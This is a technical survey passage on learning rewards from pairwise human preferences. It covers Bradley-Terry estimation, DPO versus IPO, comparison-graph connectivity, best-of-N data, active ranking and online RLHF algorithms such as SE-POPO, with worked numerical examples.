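Large reward differences are the hardest to measure precisely, although it is hardest to tell which item has the higher reward when the difference is small. At a difference of 0.1, the 1,080 comparisons in the table give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06. This estimate is precise, but only just precise enough to distinguish 0.1 from zero.

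When two options' rewards differ by 5, a single comparison ranks them correctly 99.3% of the time. But it reveals little about the size of the difference, because the better option would also win 95.3% of the time at a difference of 3 and almost always at 10. Even 100 wins in a row don't determine the size. Their probability is 0.8% if the difference is 3, 51% if it is 5 and 99.5% if it is 10, so they nearly rule out 3 but are only about twice as likely at 10 as at 5.

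Whether the exact size of a large reward difference matters depends on how developers use the reward. When the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the best policy almost never produces the worse response, whether the difference is 5 or 10. With β = 5, it produces the better response 73% of the time at a difference of 5 and 88% at 10. The size also matters when developers average rewards over many responses, because one badly measured difference can dominate the average.

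### When one option always wins

If A wins all N of its comparisons with B, the likelihood σ(d)^N keeps rising as the reward difference d grows, so the estimated difference is infinite even if the true one is modest. If the true difference is 2, the better option wins all five of five comparisons 53% of the time. Such data put a lower limit on the difference but no upper limit. At the 95% level, ten straight wins rule out differences below about 1.05, and a hundred rule out differences below about 3.5.

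Ford's condition extends this to many options. It requires that, however the options are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the estimate fails without it. If one group has won every comparison with the other, doubling the strengths of all its members, which adds 0.69 to their rewards, raises the likelihood. Each further doubling raises it again, so no finite rewards maximize it. When the condition holds, the likelihood has exactly one maximum.

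The condition can fail even when every option has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but A and B have won every comparison with C and D. The gap between the two groups then has no finite estimate. A single win for C over A would make all the estimates finite, but the estimated gap between the groups would depend on that one result, with a standard error of about 1.

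Fang and colleagues report that the condition holds with high probability in large, well-connected comparison graphs. Typical reward-modelling data do not meet it, and a network flexible enough to fit every label can keep increasing the reward differences it predicts.

### How penalties and early stopping choose the number

Developers nevertheless get finite rewards, because something other than the comparisons limits them. One remedy that Fang and colleagues mention is a ridge penalty, which adds a cost for large rewards. For a single comparison that A won, suppose training minimises

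−log σ(d) + (λ/2)d².

The minimum is where σ(−d) = λd. For the same single choice, the estimated difference is 0.40 with λ = 1, 1.63 with λ = 0.1, 3.36 with λ = 0.01, and 5.24 with λ = 0.001. A Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ has the same effect, because the most probable difference given the choice is this penalised estimate. More data reduces the influence of the penalty, but slowly if the same option always wins. Ten straight wins with λ = 1 give the same estimate, 1.63, as one win with λ = 0.1.

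Early stopping works in a similar way. If we adjust d directly by gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.01, it reaches about 0.44 after 100 steps, 2.18 after 1,000, 4.57 after 10,000 and 6.90 after 100,000. It keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds only about 2.3. A real network shares its parameters among all responses, so its rewards don't follow this exact path.

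### Near-certain preferences in DPO

The same problem can make the KL penalty ineffective in DPO. In the exact solution, the policy's odds of producing A instead of B are the reference policy's odds times e^(d/β). If d is infinite, the policy never produces B, whatever β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences approach certainty.

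Small samples can create this certainty by chance. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy produces B 20% of the time. If we collect three comparisons, all three will favour A about half the time, and the DPO loss is then lowest for a policy that never produces B. Azar and colleagues expect this to happen often to responses that never win. When there are many possible responses and little data, most responses appear once or not at all, and any that lose their only comparison get a probability of zero at the minimum of the loss.

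In these cases, the best estimate of the reward difference is also infinite for a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the data. If a penalty holds the reward difference at 1.63, a policy with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities prefers A by odds of about 5 to 1. Raising β brings the policy closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can still stop its training early.

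Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect by comparing each pair of three responses once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced only A at every value of β they tried.

### IPO

Their remedy starts from a family of objectives that includes RLHF and DPO as special cases. The policy maximises

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of opposing responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and Ψ is the log-odds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 91%.

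Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself instead. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. For each comparison, the loss is

(log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β))².

If A and B are the only responses, have equal reference probabilities, and people always prefer A, IPO gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)). That is 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1, while the DPO loss is lowest at 100% in both cases. If people prefer A with frequency p, IPO's target for the gap between the log-ratios is (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 1 and a true p of 0.8, if A wins every sampled comparison by chance, IPO's target moves from 0.3 to 0.5, while DPO's moves from 1.39 to infinity.

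IPO avoids the measurement problem because it uses only the choice probability. With N comparisons, the variance of an estimated choice probability p is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The variance of an estimated reward difference is 1/(Np(1 − p)), which grows. But IPO barely distinguishes one large reward difference from another. With two responses and β = 1, a difference of 5 gives a target of 0.493, and a difference of 10 gives 0.500. Like Nash learning, IPO therefore gives little extra credit for exceptional answers. Its ranking also depends on which responses are in the data, as a Borda count's does, because it maximises the average win rate against them.

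### Later findings on IPO

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which strengthens the training signal from close pairs and weakens it for clear ones. The objection holds for any pair that people label only once. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss still leads to the correct win rates on average if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. But when each response appears in only one pair, this averaging depends on how the network generalises.

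*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither DPO nor IPO applies the KL penalty properly, because the reference model can produce responses that the preference data don't contain. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss if the comparisons leave out a response, and Hong and colleagues found the same for DPO.

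One result from the original experiments, which used only three or four possible responses, is hard to explain. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO chose a response that beats every rival 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, fitted Bradley-Terry rewards follow average win rates, which are about 50% for DPO's choice and 75% for IPO's. The exact DPO solution would also favour IPO's choice, so the result must come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

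Tests on language models have been less favourable to IPO. *ConfPO* (2025) lists it among many variants that show no consistent advantage over standard DPO. Developers who stop training well before the DPO loss reaches its minimum may already avoid much of the problem that IPO addresses.

Other remedies keep more of the original approach. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two, a chi-squared penalty and adding ordinary supervised training to DPO. Their guarantees require the data to cover only the responses of one good policy, not those of every policy. The paper also proposes a third, PEPO, which gives a similar guarantee without requiring knowledge of the data distribution, but the proof covers only policies with a separate parameter for each response.

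Developers can also collect ratings to learn how large a reward difference is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines choices with ratings. It compares its approach with an earlier method, distilled DPO, which minimizes the squared error between the policy's log-ratio gaps and the differences in rating. Ratings can distinguish a large reward difference from a very large one, which choices hardly do, but only if people use the rating scale consistently.

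### Sensitivity to strong preferences

Near-certain preferences also make predictions for other pairs unstable, as in the earlier example of two options linked through a third. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* proves that any smooth, increasing link function can cause this. Suppose we infer how often people prefer i to j from comparisons of each with k. For a link function F, a small change in the probability for i and k changes the inferred probability at the rate

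F′(r_i − r_j) / F′(r_i − r_k).

The denominator approaches zero as the preference between i and k approaches certainty, so the rate has no upper limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate is the ratio of the two pairs' Fisher informations. If people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time, an error in the first figure has about 22 times as large an effect on the inferred preference. (The paper's own example gives 0.96 for a probability that its formula puts at 0.995, which makes the effect look slightly smaller than it is.)

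Such extreme sensitivity requires strong preferences in opposite directions. If every combination of the two probabilities were equally likely, the paper's formula implies that the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in only 0.3%. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by weakening strong preferences, but the model then represents those preferences less accurately.

The paper also claims that models of longer rankings are more robust than models of pairs. However, it measures the sensitivity of the probability of a complete ranking. That probability is a product of several factors below 1, so part of the apparent robustness may arise because the probability is smaller.

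One experiment tested for sensitivity in a trained language model by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. No data compared the first animal with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference for the first over the third should jump from 0% to 84% as that rate rises from 0% to 5%, then change slowly.

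The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicts. The experimenters suspect that training difficulties and the language model's existing biases explain the discrepancy.

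## How many comparisons a ranking needs, and how many the model saves

To rank many options, we combine comparisons of different pairs, and some sets of pairs work much better for this than others. The number of comparisons needed also depends on whether we choose all the pairs in advance or choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and on what we assume about the rewards.

### Error as resistance

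If people compare two nearly equal options m times, the estimated reward difference has a variance of about 4/m. With more options, we can picture each compared pair as a resistor of resistance 4/m, because the Fisher information matrix that Fang and colleagues describe has the same form as the matrix for a network of resistors. The variance of the estimated difference between any two options is therefore the network's resistance between them. Resistances along a path add up, and extra paths lower the total.

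Suppose there are 10 nearly equal options and 900 comparisons, divided equally among the chosen pairs.

| Pairs that people compare | Comparisons per pair | Largest standard error between two options |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of neighbours | 100 | 0.60 |
| The same chain closed into a ring | 90 | 0.33 |
| A star (one option with each of the others) | 100 | 0.28 |
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.20 |

In the chain, nine resistances of 0.04 separate the two ends, so the variance of their estimated difference is 0.36 and the standard error is 0.6. Joining the ends of the chain gives every pair a second path and almost halves the largest standard error. In the star, any two outer options are two steps apart. When people compare all pairs, the 20 direct comparisons of two options supply a fifth of the information about their difference, and the rest comes from comparing both of them with the other eight.

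When the options differ widely, comparing only neighbors in a chain becomes more precise than comparing all pairs equally often, because pairs in which people nearly always choose the same option provide little information about the size of the difference in reward. If each option's reward is 2 higher than the next one's in the chain, the standard error of the estimated difference between the best and worst options is 0.93 for the chain and 1.56 for all pairs.

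### Error rates for pairs fixed in advance

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive minimax rates for both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. These rates describe the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. With n options and N comparisons, the squared error of the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs that people compared, is proportional to n/N whatever the shape of the comparison graph. The four designs in the table all have an average variance of 0.04 on the pairs they include. A test on pairs of the same kind as the training pairs would therefore not distinguish the chain from the full set of pairs.

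The shape of the graph matters for the rewards themselves. No method can guarantee a total squared error below a certain multiple of n²/N, and maximum likelihood keeps it below a multiple of

n / (λ₂N).

Here λ₂ measures how well the comparisons connect the options. Suppose each option is assigned a number, with the numbers summing to zero and their squares summing to one. Then λ₂ is the smallest possible average, over all the comparisons, of the squared difference between the numbers of the two options compared. It is close to zero if the options fall into groups with few comparisons between them. For the 10 options, it is 0.22 when people compare all pairs, 0.11 for the star and 0.01 for the chain.

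For a fixed total number of comparisons, the error grows with the number of options at the slowest possible rate for both the full set of pairs and the star, but faster for the chain. With 100 nearly equal options and the same total number of comparisons, the average squared error over all pairs of options is about twice as large for a star as for the full set, and 34 times as large for a chain.

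A good rate doesn't require comparing every pair. Fang and colleagues review results for pairs chosen at random, where maximum likelihood estimates all the rewards consistently if each of the n options is compared with a number of others proportional to log n. For 10,000 options, log n is about 9.

These rates assume a fixed reward range. As the range grows, the gap between the constants in the upper and lower bounds widens. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is unbounded if the range has no limit.

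They also compare choices with numerical ratings of single options. The error shrinks at the same rate with either, even though a choice conveys at most one bit, so which is better depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is. With many nearly equal options, a rating and a comparison are about equally informative if the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 1.4 units of reward.

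### Rewards that depend on features

All these rates treat each option's reward as a separate unknown. Reward models instead compute rewards from shared features, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of the reward difference over the compared pairs is at most

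C √((d + log(1/δ)) / N),

where C is a constant. The number of possible responses doesn't appear. For nearly equal options, the average variance over the compared pairs is 4(n − 1)/N with separate rewards and 4d/N with features. With 1,000 responses and 10 features, the separate rewards need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

A small average error over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons, there are cases where always picking the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. A response that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck and get a very high estimate. Pessimistic estimates lower the scores of poorly covered responses. If the policy uses them, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/N), as long as the data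 cover the best responses well enough.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating their reward difference is smaller than the true difference. Pukdee and colleagues use this to derive a bound that depends on the size of the true differences, which they call margins, and on the connectivity of the data.

Connectivity, λ, is the smallest value of a ratio that compares any two rewards the model could learn. The numerator is their average squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree on the test responses. If two rewards agree on every training pair but not on the test responses, λ is zero. This would happen if the two responses in each training pair had equal lengths, the test responses differed in length, and the model could reward length. When each response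 has its own separate reward, λ amounts to Shah and colleagues' λ₂. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

The bound holds for every positive threshold t:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least t) − D × complexity / (t²λ).

The complexity term grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more data, and D is a constant. The last term limits the share of pairs with an error above t. If the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of pairs can have an error above 0.5. If 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, the reward model must order at least 74% of all pairs correctly. Real accuracy would usually be much higher.

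In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mainly when there were few comparisons. They then varied whether the rejected responses tended to have high or low rewards. A strong tendency either way led to low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't ensure good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were large, because small margins made the order of the responses hard to learn anyway.

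They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Each reward model was a weighted sum of features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
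| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two datasets that include many safety comparisons, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback had large margins and good connectivity, but it also came from the same source as the test set, so it would probably have won anyway. PKU-SafeRLHF scored lower than HH-RLHF on both measures but was slightly more accurate, a difference within the noise. The datasets' annotators also valued different things, and a reward model that learned to prefer cautious answers could do badly on general instructions however well connected its data were.

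### Best-of-N preference data

Developers often build preference data by sampling several responses to a prompt, choosing the best and pairing it with another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how the number of candidates, here called k, affects the reward that a Bradley-Terry fit recovers, assuming that the judge always identifies the best candidate.

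The simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same source. The rejected response is then sometimes better than the chosen one, and these apparent upsets keep the fitted rewards finite. Let F(y) be the share of the source's responses that are no better than y. If no single response is common, the fitted reward difference between y and y′ is approximately

(k − 1) log(F(y) / F(y′)).

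The fitted reward puts the responses in the right order, but the size of the differences depends only on the responses' percentiles and k, not on how much better one response actually is than another. A response at the 90th percentile gets a reward 1.8 higher than the median response if k is 4, and 8.8 higher if k is 16. Changing k without changing β therefore also changes how far the policy moves from the reference model.

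Developers usually take the rejected response from the same set of candidates, choosing either a random one or the worst. The better response then wins every recorded comparison, so no finite rewards fit best, and the result depends on what limits the size of the rewards. With a fixed limit, the fit approaches that of the simpler case as k grows.

Increasing k, the number of candidates, widens the margins but makes the comparison graph less connected. Suppose the source produces 10 responses with equal probability. The chosen response is among the top three about half the time with 2 candidates and 94% of the time with 8, so a larger k leaves few comparisons between mediocre responses. If the worst candidate is always the rejected one, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best response and the worst as k grows.

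In simulations, large numbers of candidates per pair gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs on, 2 candidates did at least as well as any larger number. At 131,072 pairs, 2 candidates had an advantage of up to 10% over 8. With real prompts and responses, where a reward model acted as the judge, small numbers of candidates matched the accuracy of larger numbers as pairs were added, but never exceeded it. In these experiments, 2,048 pairs with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with 2 candidates each.

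Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large k when labels are scarce, but this advice depends on how much work each label takes. They say that finding the best of k candidates takes at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes k − 1 comparisons in total. If people judged the real prompts two responses at a time, the 2,048 pairs with 16 candidates would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 simple pairs. A large k saves work only if people can pick the best of many responses much faster than by comparing them two at a time, as may be possible with images.

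Developers can also change which responses the source produces. The fitted difference between two responses is larger when more of the source's responses fall between them. Adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers. Adding high-scoring responses reduced accuracy on that dataset, on mathematics problems and on general instructions.

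### Choosing each pair after seeing earlier answers

If we can see the answers as they arrive, we can stop comparing options whose rank is already clear. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that does this without assuming a link function. It ranks options by their Borda count, which is their average win rate against the others. This gives the same order as the rewards if the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model is true.

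Suppose we want to find the best 10 of 100 options. In each round, people compare every unsettled option with a randomly chosen opponent, and the algorithm updates each option's win rate and confidence interval. It puts an option in the top group when the option's interval lies clearly above the eleventh-placed option's, and in the bottom group when it lies clearly below the tenth-placed option's. It then removes the settled options and repeats the process until every option is settled. With more groups, the same procedure can produce a complete ranking.

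The number of comparisons needed to settle an option is roughly one divided by the square of its gap, the difference between its win rate and that of the nearest option on the other side of the boundary. If we choose the pairs adaptively, the total is the sum of these numbers, up to logarithmic factors. If we fix the pairs in advance, every option needs as many comparisons as the hardest one. For example, if the win rates of 100 options are evenly spaced and we only want to find the best, choosing adaptively takes about 38 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a complete ranking of the same options, the two formulas give the same total because every option is equally close to its nearest neighbour.

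Choosing pairs adaptively can help even when the answers contain cycles and asking about a pair again always gives the same answer. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) looks for an order of n options that contradicts as few of the n(n − 1)/2 answers as possible. The method needs about n times a power of log n answers to get within a small percentage of the minimum number of contradictions. With randomly sampled pairs, the standard guarantee can require as many answers as there are pairs to place options within a few positions of their best ones.

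Ailon's method starts with quicksort, which repeatedly picks an option and places the others above or below it. It then moves an option when a sample of its comparisons suggests a better position, and divides the list into ordered blocks. The order of the blocks determines the order of any two options in different blocks. Inside the large blocks, every order contradicts many of the answers, so a modest random sample of pairs is enough to find an order nearly as good as the best.

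### Why the Bradley-Terry form saves so little

Heckel and colleagues also bound how many comparisons an algorithm could save by knowing that the Bradley-Terry model is true. They prove that any reliable algorithm, even one that knows the exact link function, needs at least a constant times the same sum of one over squared gaps. Knowing the model therefore saves at most a logarithmic factor, as long as choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

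The Bradley-Terry model saves little when ranking 100 options by average win rate, because the ranking requires only 100 averages and the model still has 99 parameters. The saving would be large for someone who wanted to predict the outcome of every pair, since the model reduces 4,950 choice probabilities to those 99 parameters.

The model also can't make a small difference in reward easier to detect. If one option's reward rises by 0.1, its chance of winning any comparison rises by at most 2.5 percentage points, and comparisons between other options don't change at all. Detecting the change takes on the order of 1,600 comparisons that include this option, whether or not we know the curve. The same is true of every other option, because each has its own free parameter.

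The condition about probabilities near 0 and 1 matters because the constant in the lower bound shrinks quickly as the range of rewards grows. The constant is 0.16 for a range of 0.5, where no option beats another more than 62.5% of the time. It falls to 0.07 for a range of 1.1 and to about 0.000002 for a range of 5, where the theorem does not rule out very large savings.

If the better option always wins, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 options in 99 comparisons, and sorting methods can use transitivity to skip many pairs. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of n² log n comparisons for n options, or about 46,000 for 100 options before constants, because it compares options with random opponents until it has estimated their win rates precisely.

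Relying on the model makes an algorithm less robust to departures from it. Heckel and colleagues simulated the search for the best of 10 options and compared their algorithm with two others, one designed for the Bradley-Terry model and one that relies on strong stochastic transitivity and a related condition. When the model was true, their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than the other two unless some choices were nearly certain. When they replaced a share of the choice probabilities with random numbers, their algorithm still found the option with the highest average win rate as reliably as guaranteed. The other two needed many more comparisons and often named the wrong option, even after small departures from the model. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that these two were not designed for such data.

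### Structure that saves more

A ranking can need far fewer comparisons when comparing some options reveals something about others. In a 2011 analysis that Shah and colleagues mention, Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak assumed that each option has a known position in a low-dimensional space and that people prefer whichever option is closer to an unknown ideal point.

Suppose 100 responses differ only in length, and a reader always prefers whichever of two responses is closer to their ideal length. Each choice then shows whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two lengths. The 4,950 pairs have at most 4,950 different midpoints, which divide the possible lengths into at most 4,951 intervals, and every ideal length within an interval gives the same ranking. We can halve the remaining intervals with each comparison, so we need at most 13 comparisons to find the right interval and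 therefore the complete ranking. Without the assumption about length, any of the 100! orders is possible, and no method can always identify the right one with fewer than 525 yes-or-no answers.

Zhu and colleagues' bound shows that features also save comparisons when choices are noisy. The saving comes from the shared weights and would be similar with a normal curve instead of the logistic one. But using features also assumes that they capture everything readers care about. If they leave something out, more comparisons can't correct the resulting error.

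### Asking for the best of several options

Instead of comparing two options, people could pick the best of k. How much this helps depends on how close the options are. Assume the multi-option form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^r. If the options are nearly equal, the Fisher information in one such choice equals that of

2(k − 1) / k

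pairwise comparisons among the same options. This is 1.33 for three options, 1.5 for four and 1.8 for ten, and it never reaches 2. Since ten responses take much longer to read than two, pairwise comparisons are the better use of time here.

The saving is much larger if the options differ clearly. Choosing the best of k options eliminates the other k − 1, so finding the best of 100 takes 33 choices among four options, compared with 99 pairwise comparisons.

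A complete ranking reveals more than a single choice. The usual model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, assumes that people pick the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. Under this model, ranking four nearly equal options gives as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, and ranking ten gives as much as 14.

InstructGPT's developers, who trained this early OpenAI language model with RLHF, split each ranking of k responses into all k(k − 1)/2 pairs before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method still converges to the true reward, but with more variance than fitting the rankings directly, because it treats overlapping pairs as independent. For nearly equal options, the variance is only about 6% larger for rankings of four and 15% larger for rankings of ten. These figures depend on Luce's choice axiom, which may fail when some of the responses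 are near-copies of each other.

### Rules for selecting pairs

Several recent methods choose the pairs that should reduce the error of a ranking most. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule for choosing which pairs to label on a fixed budget. If p is the estimated probability of preferring one option to the other, the rule makes the probability of labelling a pair proportional to

influence × √(p(1 − p) / cost),

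up to upper and lower limits. Influence here is how much the scores change when p changes.

The best pairs to compare therefore depend on the kind of score. For average win rates, every pair has the same influence, so the rule favours close pairs. At equal cost, it selects an evenly matched pair 2.4 times as often as one where people prefer the better option 95.3% of the time. For the least-squares version of the Bradley-Terry reward, a pair's influence is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the rule instead selects the lopsided pair 2.4 times as often. Frauen and colleagues don't assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, so they can't infer the log-odds of a lopsided pair from closer pairs and have to measure them directly.

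In simulations, the rule reduced the squared error by 8% for average win rates and 4% for Bradley-Terry rewards, compared with choosing pairs at random, but the uncertainty was far larger than these differences.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) ranks items such as school essays by starting from a prior distribution over the rewards and updating it after each comparison. It tests four rules for choosing the next pair to compare. The entropy rule picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The other three pick the pair whose comparison is expected to most improve the final ranking or its reliability. In simulations, the entropy rule recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to spread the estimated rewards far apart relative to their uncertainty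 did better. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips had little effect on the ranking.

Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from school assessment research that adaptive selection biases the statistics and inflates the usual reliability score, which can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. They also cite an analysis of 101 assessment datasets which suggests that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. By the resistance calculation, ten comparisons per essay leave a standard error of about 0.9 in the reward difference between two similar essays. Ten comparisons are therefore enough to separate strong essays from weak ones, but not to order those close in quality.

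## Choosing comparisons during learning when rewards span a wide range

The ranking methods above work with a fixed set of options. When a language model is trained, the options change as the model improves, and developers can collect new comparisons during training. This arrangement, known as online RLHF, lets a learner choose which responses people compare next. But when rewards span a wide range, a new policy's responses may be so much better than the ones they are compared with that people's choices provide almost no information.

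### Regret and the online setting

In each round of online RLHF, the learner draws a prompt and generates two responses, a person picks the better one, and the learner updates its policy. One response normally comes from the current policy. The other comes from a comparison policy, which may be the current policy itself, the reference model or some policy in between.

Regret is the total reward lost while learning. If the best policy earns an average reward of 3, and the learner's policies earn 1, 2 and 2.5 in three rounds, the regret is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A good learner's regret grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round approaches zero.

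A regret bound also limits the number of comparisons needed to find a good policy. If the regret is at most C√T, a policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of at most C/√T. About (C/ε)² rounds are therefore enough to reduce the expected shortfall to ε, so an extra factor of κ in the regret bound multiplies this number of comparisons by κ².

Regret measures the reward lost by producing poor responses during learning, which matters for a recommender system whose users see the options it is testing. Developers who pay annotators usually care more about how many comparisons they need.

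### How the exponential factor arises

The usual proofs first limit the error in the predicted choice probabilities and then convert it into an error in reward:

error in reward difference ≈ error in probability / slope of the sigmoid.

At a reward difference of 10 the slope is 0.000045, so an error of 0.001 percentage points in the probability becomes an error of 0.22 in the reward. In the worst case, the error grows by the curvature constant κ, which is about e^(R_max). In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential factor in all earlier bounds for online RLHF to this conversion from probability to reward. They expect large reward ranges to be common, for example when a question has one correct answer and people almost always prefer it.

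Chen and colleagues argue that the factor reflects a weakness in existing algorithms as well as in the proofs. Several methods take one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0, the current policy's response 8 and the best response 10. The current response beats the reference response 99.966% of the time, and the best response beats it 99.995% of the time. Distinguishing these rates would take roughly 35,000 comparisons of each response with the reference. If people compared the two good responses directly, they would prefer the better one 88.1% of the time, and about a dozen comparisons would be enough.

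Chen and colleagues say that Xie and others, who proposed the exploration method XPO in 2024, conjectured that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable. The example supports this conjecture for a learner that must use a poor reference response in every comparison and treats each response's reward as a separate unknown. A learner that can choose other responses to compare against may do much better.

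### Measuring a large difference in small steps

Intermediate options make a large reward difference easier to measure. With n direct comparisons, the estimate of a difference of 10 has a variance of about 22,000/n.

If four intermediate responses divide the difference into five steps of 2, each step gets n/5 comparisons, and its estimate has a variance of 9.5/(n/5), or about 48/n. The five variances add up to about 240/n. The intermediate responses therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed for the same variance by a factor of more than 90.

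Covering a range of R in R/2 steps of 2 gives a variance of about 2.4R²/n. Doubling the range from 10 to 20 then multiplies the variance by 4, compared with about 22,000 for direct comparisons.

A learner can't set up such a chain in advance, because the rewards are unknown and it may not yet be able to produce responses of intermediate quality. But it only has to find responses that beat its current ones, then use those as the next opponents. This doesn't require knowing that the best response's reward is exactly 10 higher than the reference's.

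### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization). It runs a simpler procedure, POPO, several times and improves the comparison policy after each run.

Within a run, the comparison policy stays fixed. In each round, the current policy and the comparison policy produce one response each, a person chooses between them, and the learner updates its policy. Write Δ(y, y′) for the reward difference that DPO infers from a policy, which is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The new policy maximises

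sum of log σ(Δ(y_w, y_l)) + α × average of σ(Δ(y, y′)).

The sum over the recorded comparisons is the usual DPO objective. In the second term, y comes from the policy being trained and y′ from the comparison policy, so this term is the policy's own estimate of how often it would win. The weight α sets how much this bonus counts.

The bonus makes the learner optimistic. Suppose two rewards fit the past comparisons equally well, but under one, a rarely tried kind of response would win 90% of the time, while under the other, nothing would win more than 60%. The bonus favours the first reward, so the policy tries the new kind of response. If the optimism was justified, the policy has improved, and if not, the next comparisons will correct it. Earlier methods used a similar bonus based on the estimated reward. The new bonus is based on the win rate, which can't exceed 1, so raising an already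 high reward estimate adds almost nothing to the bonus.

POPO's guarantee bounds preference regret, the total amount by which the policy's win rate against the comparison policy falls short of the best policy's win rate. With d features, the bound grows roughly as √(dT) and contains no exponential factor. But a small shortfall in win rate can correspond to a large shortfall in reward. In the earlier example, rewards of 8 and 10 gave almost the same win rate against an opponent with a reward of 0.

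Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the current response is at most 1 better than its opponent. In that case,

shortfall in reward ≤ 20 R_max × shortfall in win rate.

The current response then wins at most 73.1% of the time. If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, their win rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, and the reward shortfall can't exceed R_max. The win rates also differ by at least 5 points if the current response wins less than 45% of the time, since the best response wins at least half. In the remaining cases, both responses have rewards close to the opponent's, where the slope of the sigmoid is well above 1/20.

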